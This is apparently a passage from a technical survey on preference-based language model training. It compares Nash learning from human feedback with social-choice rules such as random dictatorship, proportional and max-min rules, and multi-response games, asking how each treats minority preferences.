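
### A minority outside the cycle

The third case has four answers. Sixty percent of users put *d* last and are evenly split between three rankings: *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*; *b*, *c*, *a*, *d*; and *c*, *a*, *b*, *d*. The other 40% put *d* first and are evenly split between the same three orders of *a*, *b* and *c*. Two thirds of all users prefer *a* to *b*, two thirds *b* to *c*, and two thirds *c* to *a*. Each of *a*, *b* and *c* beats *d* by 60 to 40.

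The Nash policy outputs *a*, *b* and *c* a third of the time each. *d* wins only 40% of the time against this mixture, so the policy never outputs it.

| Group | Share of users | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put *d* last | 60% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Put *d* first | 40% | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

This policy would score highly on a diversity test because it divides its answers evenly among *a*, *b* and *c*. Yet it never gives *d*, which is the first choice of 40% of users, compared with 20% for each of the other three.

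The policy excludes *d* because a Nash policy only gives answers in the Smith set, which here contains only *a*, *b* and *c*, since each of them beats *d*. Whenever more than half of users rank every answer in some group above all the others, the Smith set lies inside that group, even if those users agree on nothing else. In this example, the 60% have three different favourites and no common order, but because they all rank *d* last, they determine which answers the model can give.

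The size of the minority makes no difference until the group becomes a majority. If the group that puts *d* first grows from 40% to 49% of users, *d* still gets zero probability. At 51%, *d* is a Condorcet winner and gets all the probability, so the other 49% get their last choice every time.

### Testing the claim about minority preferences

Liu and colleagues argue that a model that always gives the same response to a prompt can suppress minority preferences, even if that response is widely liked. They argue that this matters most when the prompt asks for an opinion rather than a fact. When there is no Condorcet winner, Nash training produces a mix of responses, and they therefore see this as a way to preserve minority preferences.

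The argument is sound for groups whose favourites are in the mixture. In the 35/40/25 example, all three groups are minorities, and each gets its favourite at least a fifth of the time. In the third case, only 20% of users favour *a*, and the policy gives it a third of the time. If the model always answered *a*, the supporters of *b* and *c* would never get their favourite. The mixture even helps the 40% a little. With a fixed answer of *a*, the third of them who rank *a* last would get their worst answer every time, while the mixture spreads that outcome evenly among them.

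But the claim doesn't hold for minorities in general. The third case has no Condorcet winner and a properly mixed equilibrium, yet the largest group with a shared favourite never receives that answer. The equilibrium guarantees that no alternative beats it more than half the time. An answer that 40% of users rank first and 60% rank last wins 40% of the time against anything else, so leaving it out never violates the guarantee.

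Being inside the Smith set is not enough either. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in a single cycle, where the only equilibrium gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ a third each and y₄ nothing. They present it as a preference matrix, without saying who holds the preferences. Three equal groups of users can produce that matrix:

| Group's ranking | Share of users | Gets its first choice |
|---|---|---|
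| y₄, y₁, y₂, y₃ | 1/3 | 0% |
| y₂, y₃, y₄, y₁ | 1/3 | 33% |
| y₃, y₁, y₂, y₄ | 1/3 | 33% |

The policy outputs y₁ a third of the time, although no user ranks it first, and never outputs y₄, which a third of users rank first.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that Nash training could preserve preferences for every response, because when majorities are random, a single cycle usually includes every response in a long list. The four-response example shows why this doesn't follow. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with up to 30 alternatives, under several assumptions about voters, in which the maximal lottery used fewer than four alternatives on average. On a question with 30 positions, that would leave more than 26 with no probability on average.

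Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that equilibria may overlook some preferences inside the cycle, and call for more refined methods. The same five researchers, cited here as Shi and colleagues, say more cautiously in their later paper on payoffs that such methods preserve diversity "at least partially".

### Why changing the payoff does not produce target shares

A developer might try to solve the problem by replacing the win rate with a different payoff, some other function of the preference shares chosen so that the equilibrium gives each answer a target probability. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth function achieves this for every target.

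The argument starts with preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry formula, for which preference matching requires a policy π\*(y) proportional to exp(r(y)). Such preferences have a Condorcet winner unless there are ties, so a payoff that leads the policy to choose Condorcet winners cannot match this target. Win rates and log-odds are both payoffs of this kind, so neither can match it. The theorem also covers payoffs that do not lead the policy to choose Condorcet winners.

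Its assumptions reflect what a developer could learn from comparisons. When the trained model answers i and its opponent answers j, the payoff is f(π\*ᵢ / π\*ⱼ), a smooth function of the ratio between the two targets. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that ratio is the odds that a person prefers i to j. When both players give the same answer, the payoff is a constant C. Neither f nor C may depend on the target or on n, the number of possible responses. π\* must also be the trained model's only equilibrium policy, since otherwise training could end at a different policy.

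The proof looks at the game from the opponent's side. If π\* uses every response and is the only solution, the opponent must do equally well with each of its own responses. That means the trained model's average payoff has to be the same number t against every j:

C π\*ⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ π\*ᵢ f(π\*ᵢ / π\*ⱼ) = t

This has to be true for every possible target, so it must stay true when a little probability moves from one response to another. Comparing the effect of such a move on the equations for two different values of j shows that f(x) + x f′(x) must be constant. The only functions with that property have the form

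f(x) = A + B / x.

Putting this back into the first equation gives the trained model's average payoff against response j:

A + [C − A + (n − 1)B] π\*ⱼ

For this to be the same against every j, the expression in square brackets must be zero, so A = C + (n − 1)B. Since none of the three constants may depend on n, this equation must hold for every n, which requires B = 0 and A = C. The payoff is then the same for every pair of answers, so every policy is an equilibrium and π\* is no longer the only one.

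The last step shows that the result can be avoided if the payoff may depend on n. One payoff that works is −π\*ⱼ / π\*ᵢ for different answers and n − 1 for the same answer. On the 51–49 prompt, the trained model gets 1 when the two players agree, about −0.96 when it answers *a* against *b*, and about −1.04 when it answers *b* against *a*. If it answers *a* 51% of the time, its average payoff is zero whatever the opponent does. With any other mixture, its average payoff is negative against one of the two answers. Shi and colleagues consider this payoff impractical because n is enormous and unknown for free text. That objection is weaker for a developer who works with a fixed list of positions and therefore knows n.

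The theorem also doesn't cover games with a KL penalty, which Shi and colleagues leave to future work. At least one such game does match the target, though only because of the penalty. Under Bradley-Terry preferences, log-odds payoffs turn the game into ordinary reward maximization with a KL penalty, which gives exactly π\* when the reference policy is uniform and τ = 1.

Cyclic preferences pose a more basic difficulty. They do not follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody has yet worked out what the preference-matching target should be in that case.

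### Rules that aim at shares or at the worst-off group

Other rules are designed to reflect the groups' shares or to benefit the worst-off group, rather than to win majority contests. The table compares three of these rules with the Nash policy on the three cases.

| Rule | 51–49 split (*a* / *b*) | Uneven cycle (*a* / *b* / *c*) | Minority outside the cycle (*a* / *b* / *c* / *d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
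| Nash policy | 100 / 0% | 50 / 30 / 20% | 33 / 33 / 33 / 0% |
| Random dictatorship | 51 / 49% | 35 / 40 / 25% | 20 / 20 / 20 / 40% |
| Proportional rule using pairwise shares | 51 / 49% | 35 / 40 / 25% | 24 / 24 / 24 / 29% |
| Max-min with evenly spaced values | 50 / 50% | 33 / 33 / 33% | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25% |

*Random dictatorship* draws a user at random and gives that user's favourite answer, so every group gets its first choice with a probability at least equal to its share of the population. Brandl and colleagues call the rule highly fair and say it has practical uses in assigning objects to people. They credit Allan Gibbard and Hugo Sonnenschein with the result that random dictatorships are the only rules under which no user can gain by submitting a false ranking and no answer is chosen if everyone prefers some other answer.

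The Nash policy rewards false rankings. In the 35/40/25 example, the largest group could claim to rank *c* first, *b* second and *a* last. Combined with the 25% who really rank *c* first, the group would make *c* a Condorcet winner. It would then get its true second choice every time, instead of its last choice half the time. Under random dictatorship, the same lie would only hurt the group, because the 40% of answers that it gets for *b* when it is honest would go to *c*.

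Random dictatorship ignores everything users rank below their first choice. Suppose 51% of users rank *a* first, *c* second and *b* last, while 49% rank *b* first, *c* second and *a* last. Everyone would accept *c*, but the rule never gives it, and each user gets their worst answer about half the time. The rule also loses to other policies. In the third case, a model that always answers *a* beats it 54% of the time. If 1% of users want a false or dangerous answer, the model gives that answer 1% of the time, so the rule makes sense only for questions where every position on the list is acceptable.

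*Population-proportional preference learning* aims for the same shares without asking anyone for a first choice. Everyone who ranks an answer first also prefers it to each rival, so the share of people who rank it first cannot exceed its lowest win rate in pairwise comparisons. A simple version of the method gives each answer a probability proportional to this win rate.

In the 35/40/25 example, the lowest win rates of *a*, *b* and *c* are 35%, 40% and 25%. They add up to 100%, as the shares of first choices must, so they equal the true shares. In the third case, the limits are 33% for each of *a*, *b* and *c* and 40% for *d*, which add up to 140%. After scaling, *d* gets 29%. The minority gets far more than under the Nash policy but less than its 40% share, because the comparisons alone don't show which limits are too high. The rule can also give a response too much probability. In the four-response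 example above, every limit is one third, so y₁ gets 25% although nobody ranks it first. Like random dictatorship, this method gives up the guarantee that a Condorcet winner gets all the probability.

Halpern and colleagues describe a related approach that fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices reproduce the observed preference shares. Each reward model has its own policy, and sampling from the mixture keeps the disagreement in the output. Different sets of reward models can fit the same shares, so this approach may also fail to recover the actual groups.

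*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the worst-off group rather than on shares. It fits a separate reward to each of several groups, then trains the policy to raise the lowest group's average reward. Shi and colleagues describe the first step as using a mixture model to account for minority opinion. Suppose that, in the three cases, each user's values for the answers are evenly spaced from 1 for the first choice to 0 for the last. The best policy for the worst-off group then divides the probability equally in every case.

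This rule ignores group size. It would divide the answers 50–50 even if 99% of users preferred *a*, so the result depends heavily on who counts as a group. It also requires reward scales to be comparable between groups. If the 40% in the third case valued only *d*, the probability of *d* would rise from 25% to 40%. A method that infers groups and their rewards from comparisons can get both wrong.

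### Average welfare and its limits

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) contains one theoretical result that does favour Nash training on a measure of people's welfare. Halpern and colleagues set out the paper's main theorems. Each person has a hidden value between 0 and 1 for each response, and a policy's average welfare is the average value people get from it. A developer sees only comparisons, which many different sets of values could produce. *Distortion* is the highest average welfare any policy could achieve divided by the average welfare the chosen policy achieves, in the worst case over all values that fit the comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 10 means the policy may achieve only a tenth of the highest possible average welfare.

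People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a sharpness parameter η. At η = 50, a person who values one response 0.1 more than another picks it 99% of the time. The results below are for large η.

| Method, without a KL penalty | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Nash training | at most about η/2 |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | at least about η/2 |
| Reward training | at least about η, and at most a multiple of η² |

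Nash training therefore has the best guarantee possible with this kind of data, while reward training can be at least twice as bad. The guarantee also holds for Nash training with a KL penalty, for any reference policy and any τ, but it is then relative to the best policy that is at least as close to the reference as the trained policy.

Even the best guarantee allows large losses. Suppose that 51% of people value *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0, while 49% value *a* at 0 and *b* at 1. At η = 50, about 50.7% of comparisons favour *a*, so the Nash policy always answers *a*. Average welfare is then 0.051, while always answering *b* would give 0.49, almost ten times as much. The policy misses this gain because the comparisons don't show that the 49% care far more about the answer.

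A policy can also have high average welfare and still ignore a minority. A policy's average welfare is a weighted average of the welfare each response produces, so some single response always maximizes it. If developers knew everyone's values, the policy with the highest average welfare could therefore give the same answer every time. Mixing helps with distortion only by hedging against uncertainty about those values.

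In the third case, suppose that people value their first to fourth choices at 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Average welfare is then 0.53 for each of *a*, *b* and *c*, and 0.40 for *d*. The Nash policy never outputs *d*, so it achieves the highest possible average, but the 60% get 0.67 on average and the 40% get 0.33.

Halpern and colleagues make the same point with a response that is worth 2 to everyone and another that is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2. Multiplying people's values instead of adding them favours the first response, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Economists call this product *Nash welfare*. A Nash policy does not maximize it, though both are named after John Nash.

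Switching to an objective that protects the worst-off requires different data as well as a different training algorithm. If each annotator compares one pair, a population that is indifferent between two responses produces the same 50–50 split as one divided into two strongly opposed halves. The objective should treat those populations differently, but no amount of this data can distinguish them. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each annotator are enough, under mild structural conditions, to identify the types of people in the population and how common each is. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can serve a similar purpose, and the time someone takes to choose gives some information about how strongly they feel. Developers who want to protect minorities need to collect such data before they choose a training method, and they need to keep each person's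 answers linked, because pooling the answers into a preference matrix discards this information.

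## Choosing between one random answer and several answers

A language model answers each user separately, so its users don't have to share one answer the way an electorate shares one winner. When users disagree, a developer can have the model pick each user's answer at random, show several answers for the user to choose from, tailor the answer to the user, or write one response that covers several views. Nash training is designed to give each user one random answer, so its fairness depends on whether a lottery is a good way to share a model among users who disagree.

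### The case for a lottery

Impartiality sometimes requires a random choice. *Rolling the Dice* (Brandt, 2017) gives the example of two people who want different things. Any rule that doesn't use chance has to favour one of the people or one of the options, whereas a coin toss treats both people and both options equally. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) describes a similar argument by the economist Peter Diamond. If we only add up two people's welfare, letting one of them have their way is as good as tossing a coin, but the coin toss seems fairer.

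Fishburn defended maximal lotteries on other grounds, with a set of axioms for how a society should compare lotteries. Under those axioms, a maximal lottery is at least as good as any other. It also never selects an option if there is another that everyone prefers.

These arguments can lead to different policies. When users split 51–49 on a prompt, the fairness argument supports giving both answers a chance, while a maximal lottery always gives the majority's answer. In *Towards a Theory of Elections with Probabilistic Preferences*, Fishburn and Gehrlein (1977) compared majority rule with a proportional lottery, which for two options is the same as random dictatorship, and found that each has attractive properties the other lacks. Majority rule satisfies more people on average, but the difference is tiny when opinion is almost evenly split. At 51–49, the proportional lottery satisfies 0.51²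 + 0.49² = 50.02% of users on average, against 51% for majority rule. Unlike an unpenalized Nash policy, the lottery also avoids what Brandt calls the "tyranny of the majority".

Zeckhauser (1969), in *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives*, gives a sharper example. A club of 101 members must choose one form of entertainment. Fifty love football, fifty love ballet and one loves musicals. The football and ballet fans all rank the musical second but dislike it almost as much as their last choice. The musical beats each rival by 51 to 50, so a maximal lottery always selects it. But 100 of the 101 members would rather toss a coin between football and ballet.

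This doesn't contradict Fishburn's result, because Fishburn compares lotteries by drawing an outcome from each and counting who prefers which. However the coin lands, 51 members prefer the musical to the outcome. But Zeckhauser's members judge the coin toss as a whole, taking into account how strongly they feel about each option. A preference matrix doesn't record strength of feeling, so Nash training can't detect their preference for the coin toss. Under Zeckhauser's approach, however, when no single option beats all the others, every lottery also loses to something. Brandl and colleagues note that this problem doesn't arise under Fishburn's method.

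Lotteries are easier to accept when people face them often, because luck tends to even out over repeated draws. Brandl and colleagues expect that many people would object to a lottery for a presidential election, but they recommend lotteries for coworkers who choose a lunch spot every day or a radio station that picks songs for its listeners. In the 35/40/25 example, the users who like *c* best get it only 20% of the time, but over 20 such questions with independent draws, the chance that they never get their first choice is about 1%. Repetition doesn't help people whose favourite is left out of the mixture, such as those who are repeatedly on the losing side of 51–49 questions.

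### One draw per user

Coworkers who eat together need one restaurant, but users of a language model don't need to share an answer. This weakens Brandt's warning that a proportional lottery can leave most people unhappy with the outcome, because no single draw applies to everyone. Across millions of users, the answers match the chosen proportions almost exactly.

It also weakens the reason for using a lottery. A random draw doesn't take into account which answer each user wants. In the 35/40/25 example, the Nash policy produces every user's favourite some of the time, but gives only 34.5% of users their first choice.

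Maura-Rivero and colleagues want the model's probabilities to reflect disagreement among people, but a user who asks once sees only one answer, which may sound certain. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) argue in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* that a single definitive-looking response can lead users to assume that the model is highly certain and that the question has one correct answer.

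On factual questions, randomizing adds errors. If *a* has a 60% chance of being correct and *b* 40%, always answering *a* is right 60% of the time, while giving *a* 60% of the time and *b* 40% is right only 52% of the time. The same applies to safety advice, such as the maximum dose of a drug. Nash training can produce a mixed policy even on questions where informed people agree, because a learned preference model can contain a false cycle. Without such a cycle the equilibrium would be pure, but it could still favor a wrong answer, since a majority can be wrong. A safer design checks facts and safety first, then randomizes only among acceptable answers.

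A mixed policy also treats people inconsistently. Two people with the same tax question can get different advice, and one person can get different advice on different days. Software can keep each person's answers consistent by storing the draw and reusing it when they repeat the question. Each new question would still get a fresh draw, so nobody would be unlucky every time. But two people could still get different answers to the same question.

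### Letting the user choose

Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, study a model that shows *k* responses and lets the user pick one. The model's policy has *(k, f(k))-robust alignment* if, on every prompt, its win rate is at least f(k) against any policy that gives a single response. When users have fixed rankings, the *k* responses win if the user ranks at least one of them above the rival's response, or if one of them is identical to it.

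With *k* = 1 and f(1) = ½, this is the usual Nash guarantee. Larger values of f(k) protect smaller groups. If more than 1 − f(k) of users rank a response first, the policy must sometimes include it, because otherwise a rival that always gave that response would win too often. A guarantee of two thirds therefore protects any response that more than a third of users rank first, and a guarantee of 90% lowers that threshold to a tenth.

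The best rate that any method can guarantee for every population is k/(k + 1), which is two thirds for two responses and 80% for four. No method can guarantee more because, when k + 1 responses are equally good and users choose at random among those they see, they pick the rival's response 1/(k + 1) of the time, whichever k responses the model shows. Cai and Zheng prove that the limit is almost the same for users with fixed rankings when the list of possible responses is long.

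Sampling a Nash policy *k* times can fall far short of this rate. On the 51–49 prompt, all *k* responses are *a*, so they satisfy the same 51% of users as a single response. The majority can be arbitrarily narrow, so the policy cannot guarantee satisfying any fixed share of users above one half, however many responses the model shows.

A mixed Nash policy can also fail, as in the earlier example where 60% of users put *d* last and 40% put it first. The policy divides its answers evenly among *a*, *b* and *c*, so it wins only 60% of the time against a rival that always answers *d*, no matter how many answers it draws. The Nash policy does better in the 35/40/25 cycle because it uses all three answers. Two draws from it win at least 74% of the time against any single answer.

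### A game with k + 1 players

Cai and Zheng reach the optimal rate by changing the game. Each of *k* + 1 players picks a policy and draws one response from it. A player's payoff is the probability that a random user strictly prefers that player's response to all *k* of the others. The proof that this works has three steps:

1. The game treats all players alike, and each player's payoff is an average over that player's own responses. A standard theorem then guarantees a symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone uses the same policy π\*.
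2. Suppose every player draws from π\*. A user can strictly prefer at most one of the *k* + 1 responses to all the rest, and each player is equally likely to have drawn it. Each player's payoff is therefore at most 1/(k + 1).
3. At equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to another policy. So no single-response policy beats *k* draws from π\* more than 1/(k + 1) of the time, and the *k* draws win at least k/(k + 1) of the time.

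In related work on committee elections, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues proved that "stable" lotteries over committees exist when voters judge a committee by their favourite member. Cai and Zheng adapt work of this kind to show that a policy choosing all *k* responses together can also reach the optimal rate. However, the number of possible response sets grows exponentially with *k*, and standard training is designed for models that write one response at a time. Cai and Zheng's own game only requires sampling an ordinary model *k* times.

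### Two draws on the 51–49 prompt

With two responses per user, the game has three players. Suppose the other two players each answer *a* with probability p. Answering *a* wins only if the user prefers *a* and both others answer *b*, which happens with probability 0.51(1 − p)². Answering *b* wins with probability 0.49p². These probabilities are equal when p/(1 − p) = √(0.51/0.49), or about 1.02, so the equilibrium policy answers *a* 50.5% of the time and *b* 49.5%.

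A user who prefers *a* misses it only if both draws are *b*, which happens with probability 0.495², or 24.5%. A user who prefers *b* misses it 25.5% of the time. The table compares this policy with two alternatives.

| Two responses shown | *a* supporters who see *a* | *b* supporters who see *b* | All users who see their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two draws from the Nash policy | 100% | 0% | 51% |
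| Two draws from the three-player equilibrium | 75.5% | 74.5% | 75% |
| One copy of each answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Against a rival that always gives one answer, two draws from the three-player equilibrium win 87.5% of the time, well above the guaranteed two thirds, but the two draws are the same half the time. If a developer can list the main positions in advance, showing one response for each is simpler and better than independent sampling, which is more useful when nobody can list them.

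### How ties change the equilibrium

These results depend on how the game scores identical responses. Under Cai and Zheng's rule for users with fixed rankings, a player scores nothing for matching another player's response. With *k* = 1, if the other player answers *a* with probability *p*, answering *a* scores 0.51(1 − *p*) on average and answering *b* scores 0.49*p*, so the equilibrium is to answer *a* 51% of the time and *b* 49% of the time. In the ordinary preference game, a tie counts as half a win, and the equilibrium is always to answer *a*.

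Cai and Zheng write that their two-player game coincides with Nash learning. Their proof about repeated sampling assumes that the Nash policy always gives the majority's answer. For users with fixed rankings, the claim and the assumption both hold only if a tie counts as half a win.

An alternative rule breaks ties between the best copies at random. With two draws, the 51–49 prompt then has a 53–47 equilibrium, which still shows about 75% of users their favourite answer. The choice of tie rule matters much more for small minorities. At 90–10, the rule that rewards being different gives the minority's answer in 25% of draws, while random tie-breaking never gives it. Under random tie-breaking with two draws and two possible answers, an answer has no chance of being drawn unless more than a third of users prefer it.

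Rewarding difference can also give fringe views too much exposure. An answer that only 1% of users want would make up 9% of draws and appear in 17% of pairs. Developers who use this rule therefore need to remove false and dangerous answers first.

### From the theorem to a working interface

When *k* is greater than one, no general theorem guarantees that self-play in the (k + 1)-player game reaches the equilibrium. Cai and Zheng prove a weaker result for software that picks a training checkpoint at random and draws all *k* responses from it. With a suitable learning algorithm, the guarantee approaches k/(k + 1) as training continues. If ties are broken at random, they can also recast the problem as a two-player game for which the existing algorithm COMAL converges to an optimal policy in the limit. They leave experiments on language models to future work.

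Training also has to match the number of responses the interface shows. If a policy meets the optimal rate for *k* responses but users see only ℓ < *k*, the guarantee falls to ℓ/(*k* + 1). A policy trained for four responses guarantees 80% when users see all four, but only 20% when they see one.

The theory also assumes that someone reliably picks the user's favourite. Swoopes and colleagues studied how people read several responses. They showed each of 19 university participants a single GPT-4 response to a question and, separately, two sets of ten responses, one with similar passages highlighted. They found no statistically significant effects on workload, trust or how human the model seemed, which is unsurprising in such a small study. In interviews, some participants said they treated agreement between the responses as a sign of accuracy.

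Agreement between samples from one model can mislead, because the samples can share the same mistake. One of the study's questions was a logic puzzle about which of three people has an elder brother. Eight of the ten responses the paper reproduces began by naming the wrong person. Choosing among responses works well for matters of taste, where the user is the authority, but much less well for facts the user doesn't know.

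### Averaging pairwise win rates

Adding players does not help if each player only has to beat the others on average. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends Nash learning to several players, using a training rule that averages each player's pairwise win rates. If all the other players use the two-player Nash policy, a player's average is its win rate against that policy, which cannot exceed one half. Using the same policy gives exactly one half, so no player gains by switching, and the two-player Nash policy remains an equilibrium for any number of players. The same reasoning holds for the regularized Nash policy when every player's objective includes a KL penalty.

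The difference appears when three players answer the 51–49 prompt and two of them always answer *a*. If payoffs are average pairwise win rates, the third player earns 50% by answering *a* and 49% by answering *b*, so all three stay with *a*. In Cai and Zheng's game, the third player earns nothing by answering *a* and 49% by answering *b*.

One formula in the paper by Wu, Huang and colleagues compares a response with the whole group at once, but the stated aim and the update rule both use the average. They report higher scores than two-player methods on instruction-following tests and claim better coverage of diverse preferences. Cai and Zheng accept that training against varied opponents can improve results, but point out that using different opponent models breaks the game's symmetry, so the training no longer solves the original game.

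### Personalization

Choosing an answer to suit each user avoids both giving users a random answer and making them read several. Cai and Zheng consider a separate model for every user too expensive, but there are cheaper methods. *PrefReward* (2026) builds a profile of each user's preferences, samples several responses from a shared model and returns the one that best matches the profile. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026) describes a way to learn preferences from fewer questions, by asking the user to choose between two responses that differ on a trade-off their earlier choices have not settled.

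On the 51–49 prompt, showing a user one response picked by software that guesses their side correctly 75% of the time does as well as showing them two draws from the three-player equilibrium. But the software can only pick from what the model produces, so the model's answers must still vary. If the policy always answers *a*, every sample is *a*, and even a perfect profile of the user cannot help the 49% of users who prefer the other answer.

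Personalization needs information about each user, so it works poorly for new users and raises privacy concerns. It is also a bad way to choose factual answers, because users could get answers that match what they already believe. On political questions, it could hide from each side that the other exists.

### One response with several views

A model can also explain the main positions in a single response. In preference training, this overview is one more candidate, and whether a Nash policy ever outputs it depends on how users' opinions are divided. If every user ranks the overview second, after their own position, *a* still beats it by 51 to 49 on the 51–49 prompt, so the Nash policy always answers *a*.

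In the 35/40/25 population, no position is the first choice of a majority. The overview beats *a* by 65 to 35, *b* by 60 to 40 and *c* by 75 to 25. It is therefore the Condorcet winner, so the Nash policy gives it every time, and each user sees all three positions instead of one chosen at random.

An overview can also be like the musical in Zeckhauser's example, which almost every member ranks second but likes barely more than their last choice. Someone who wants a slogan or a persuasive speech has little use for a summary of possible approaches and would be better served by several complete drafts.

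The table matches formats to prompts on the basis of these arguments, not a direct experimental comparison.

| Prompt | Suitable format | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact or safety advice | One verified answer | Randomizing adds errors |
| Disputed moral or political question | One response with several views | The user can see the disagreement |
| Preferred tone, length or level of detail | Personalization | The same preferences apply to many prompts |
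| Name, slogan or story idea | Several responses | The user can recognize a favourite |
| Frequent, low-stakes choice for a group, such as the next song | Lottery | The group must share one outcome, and repetition spreads the luck |
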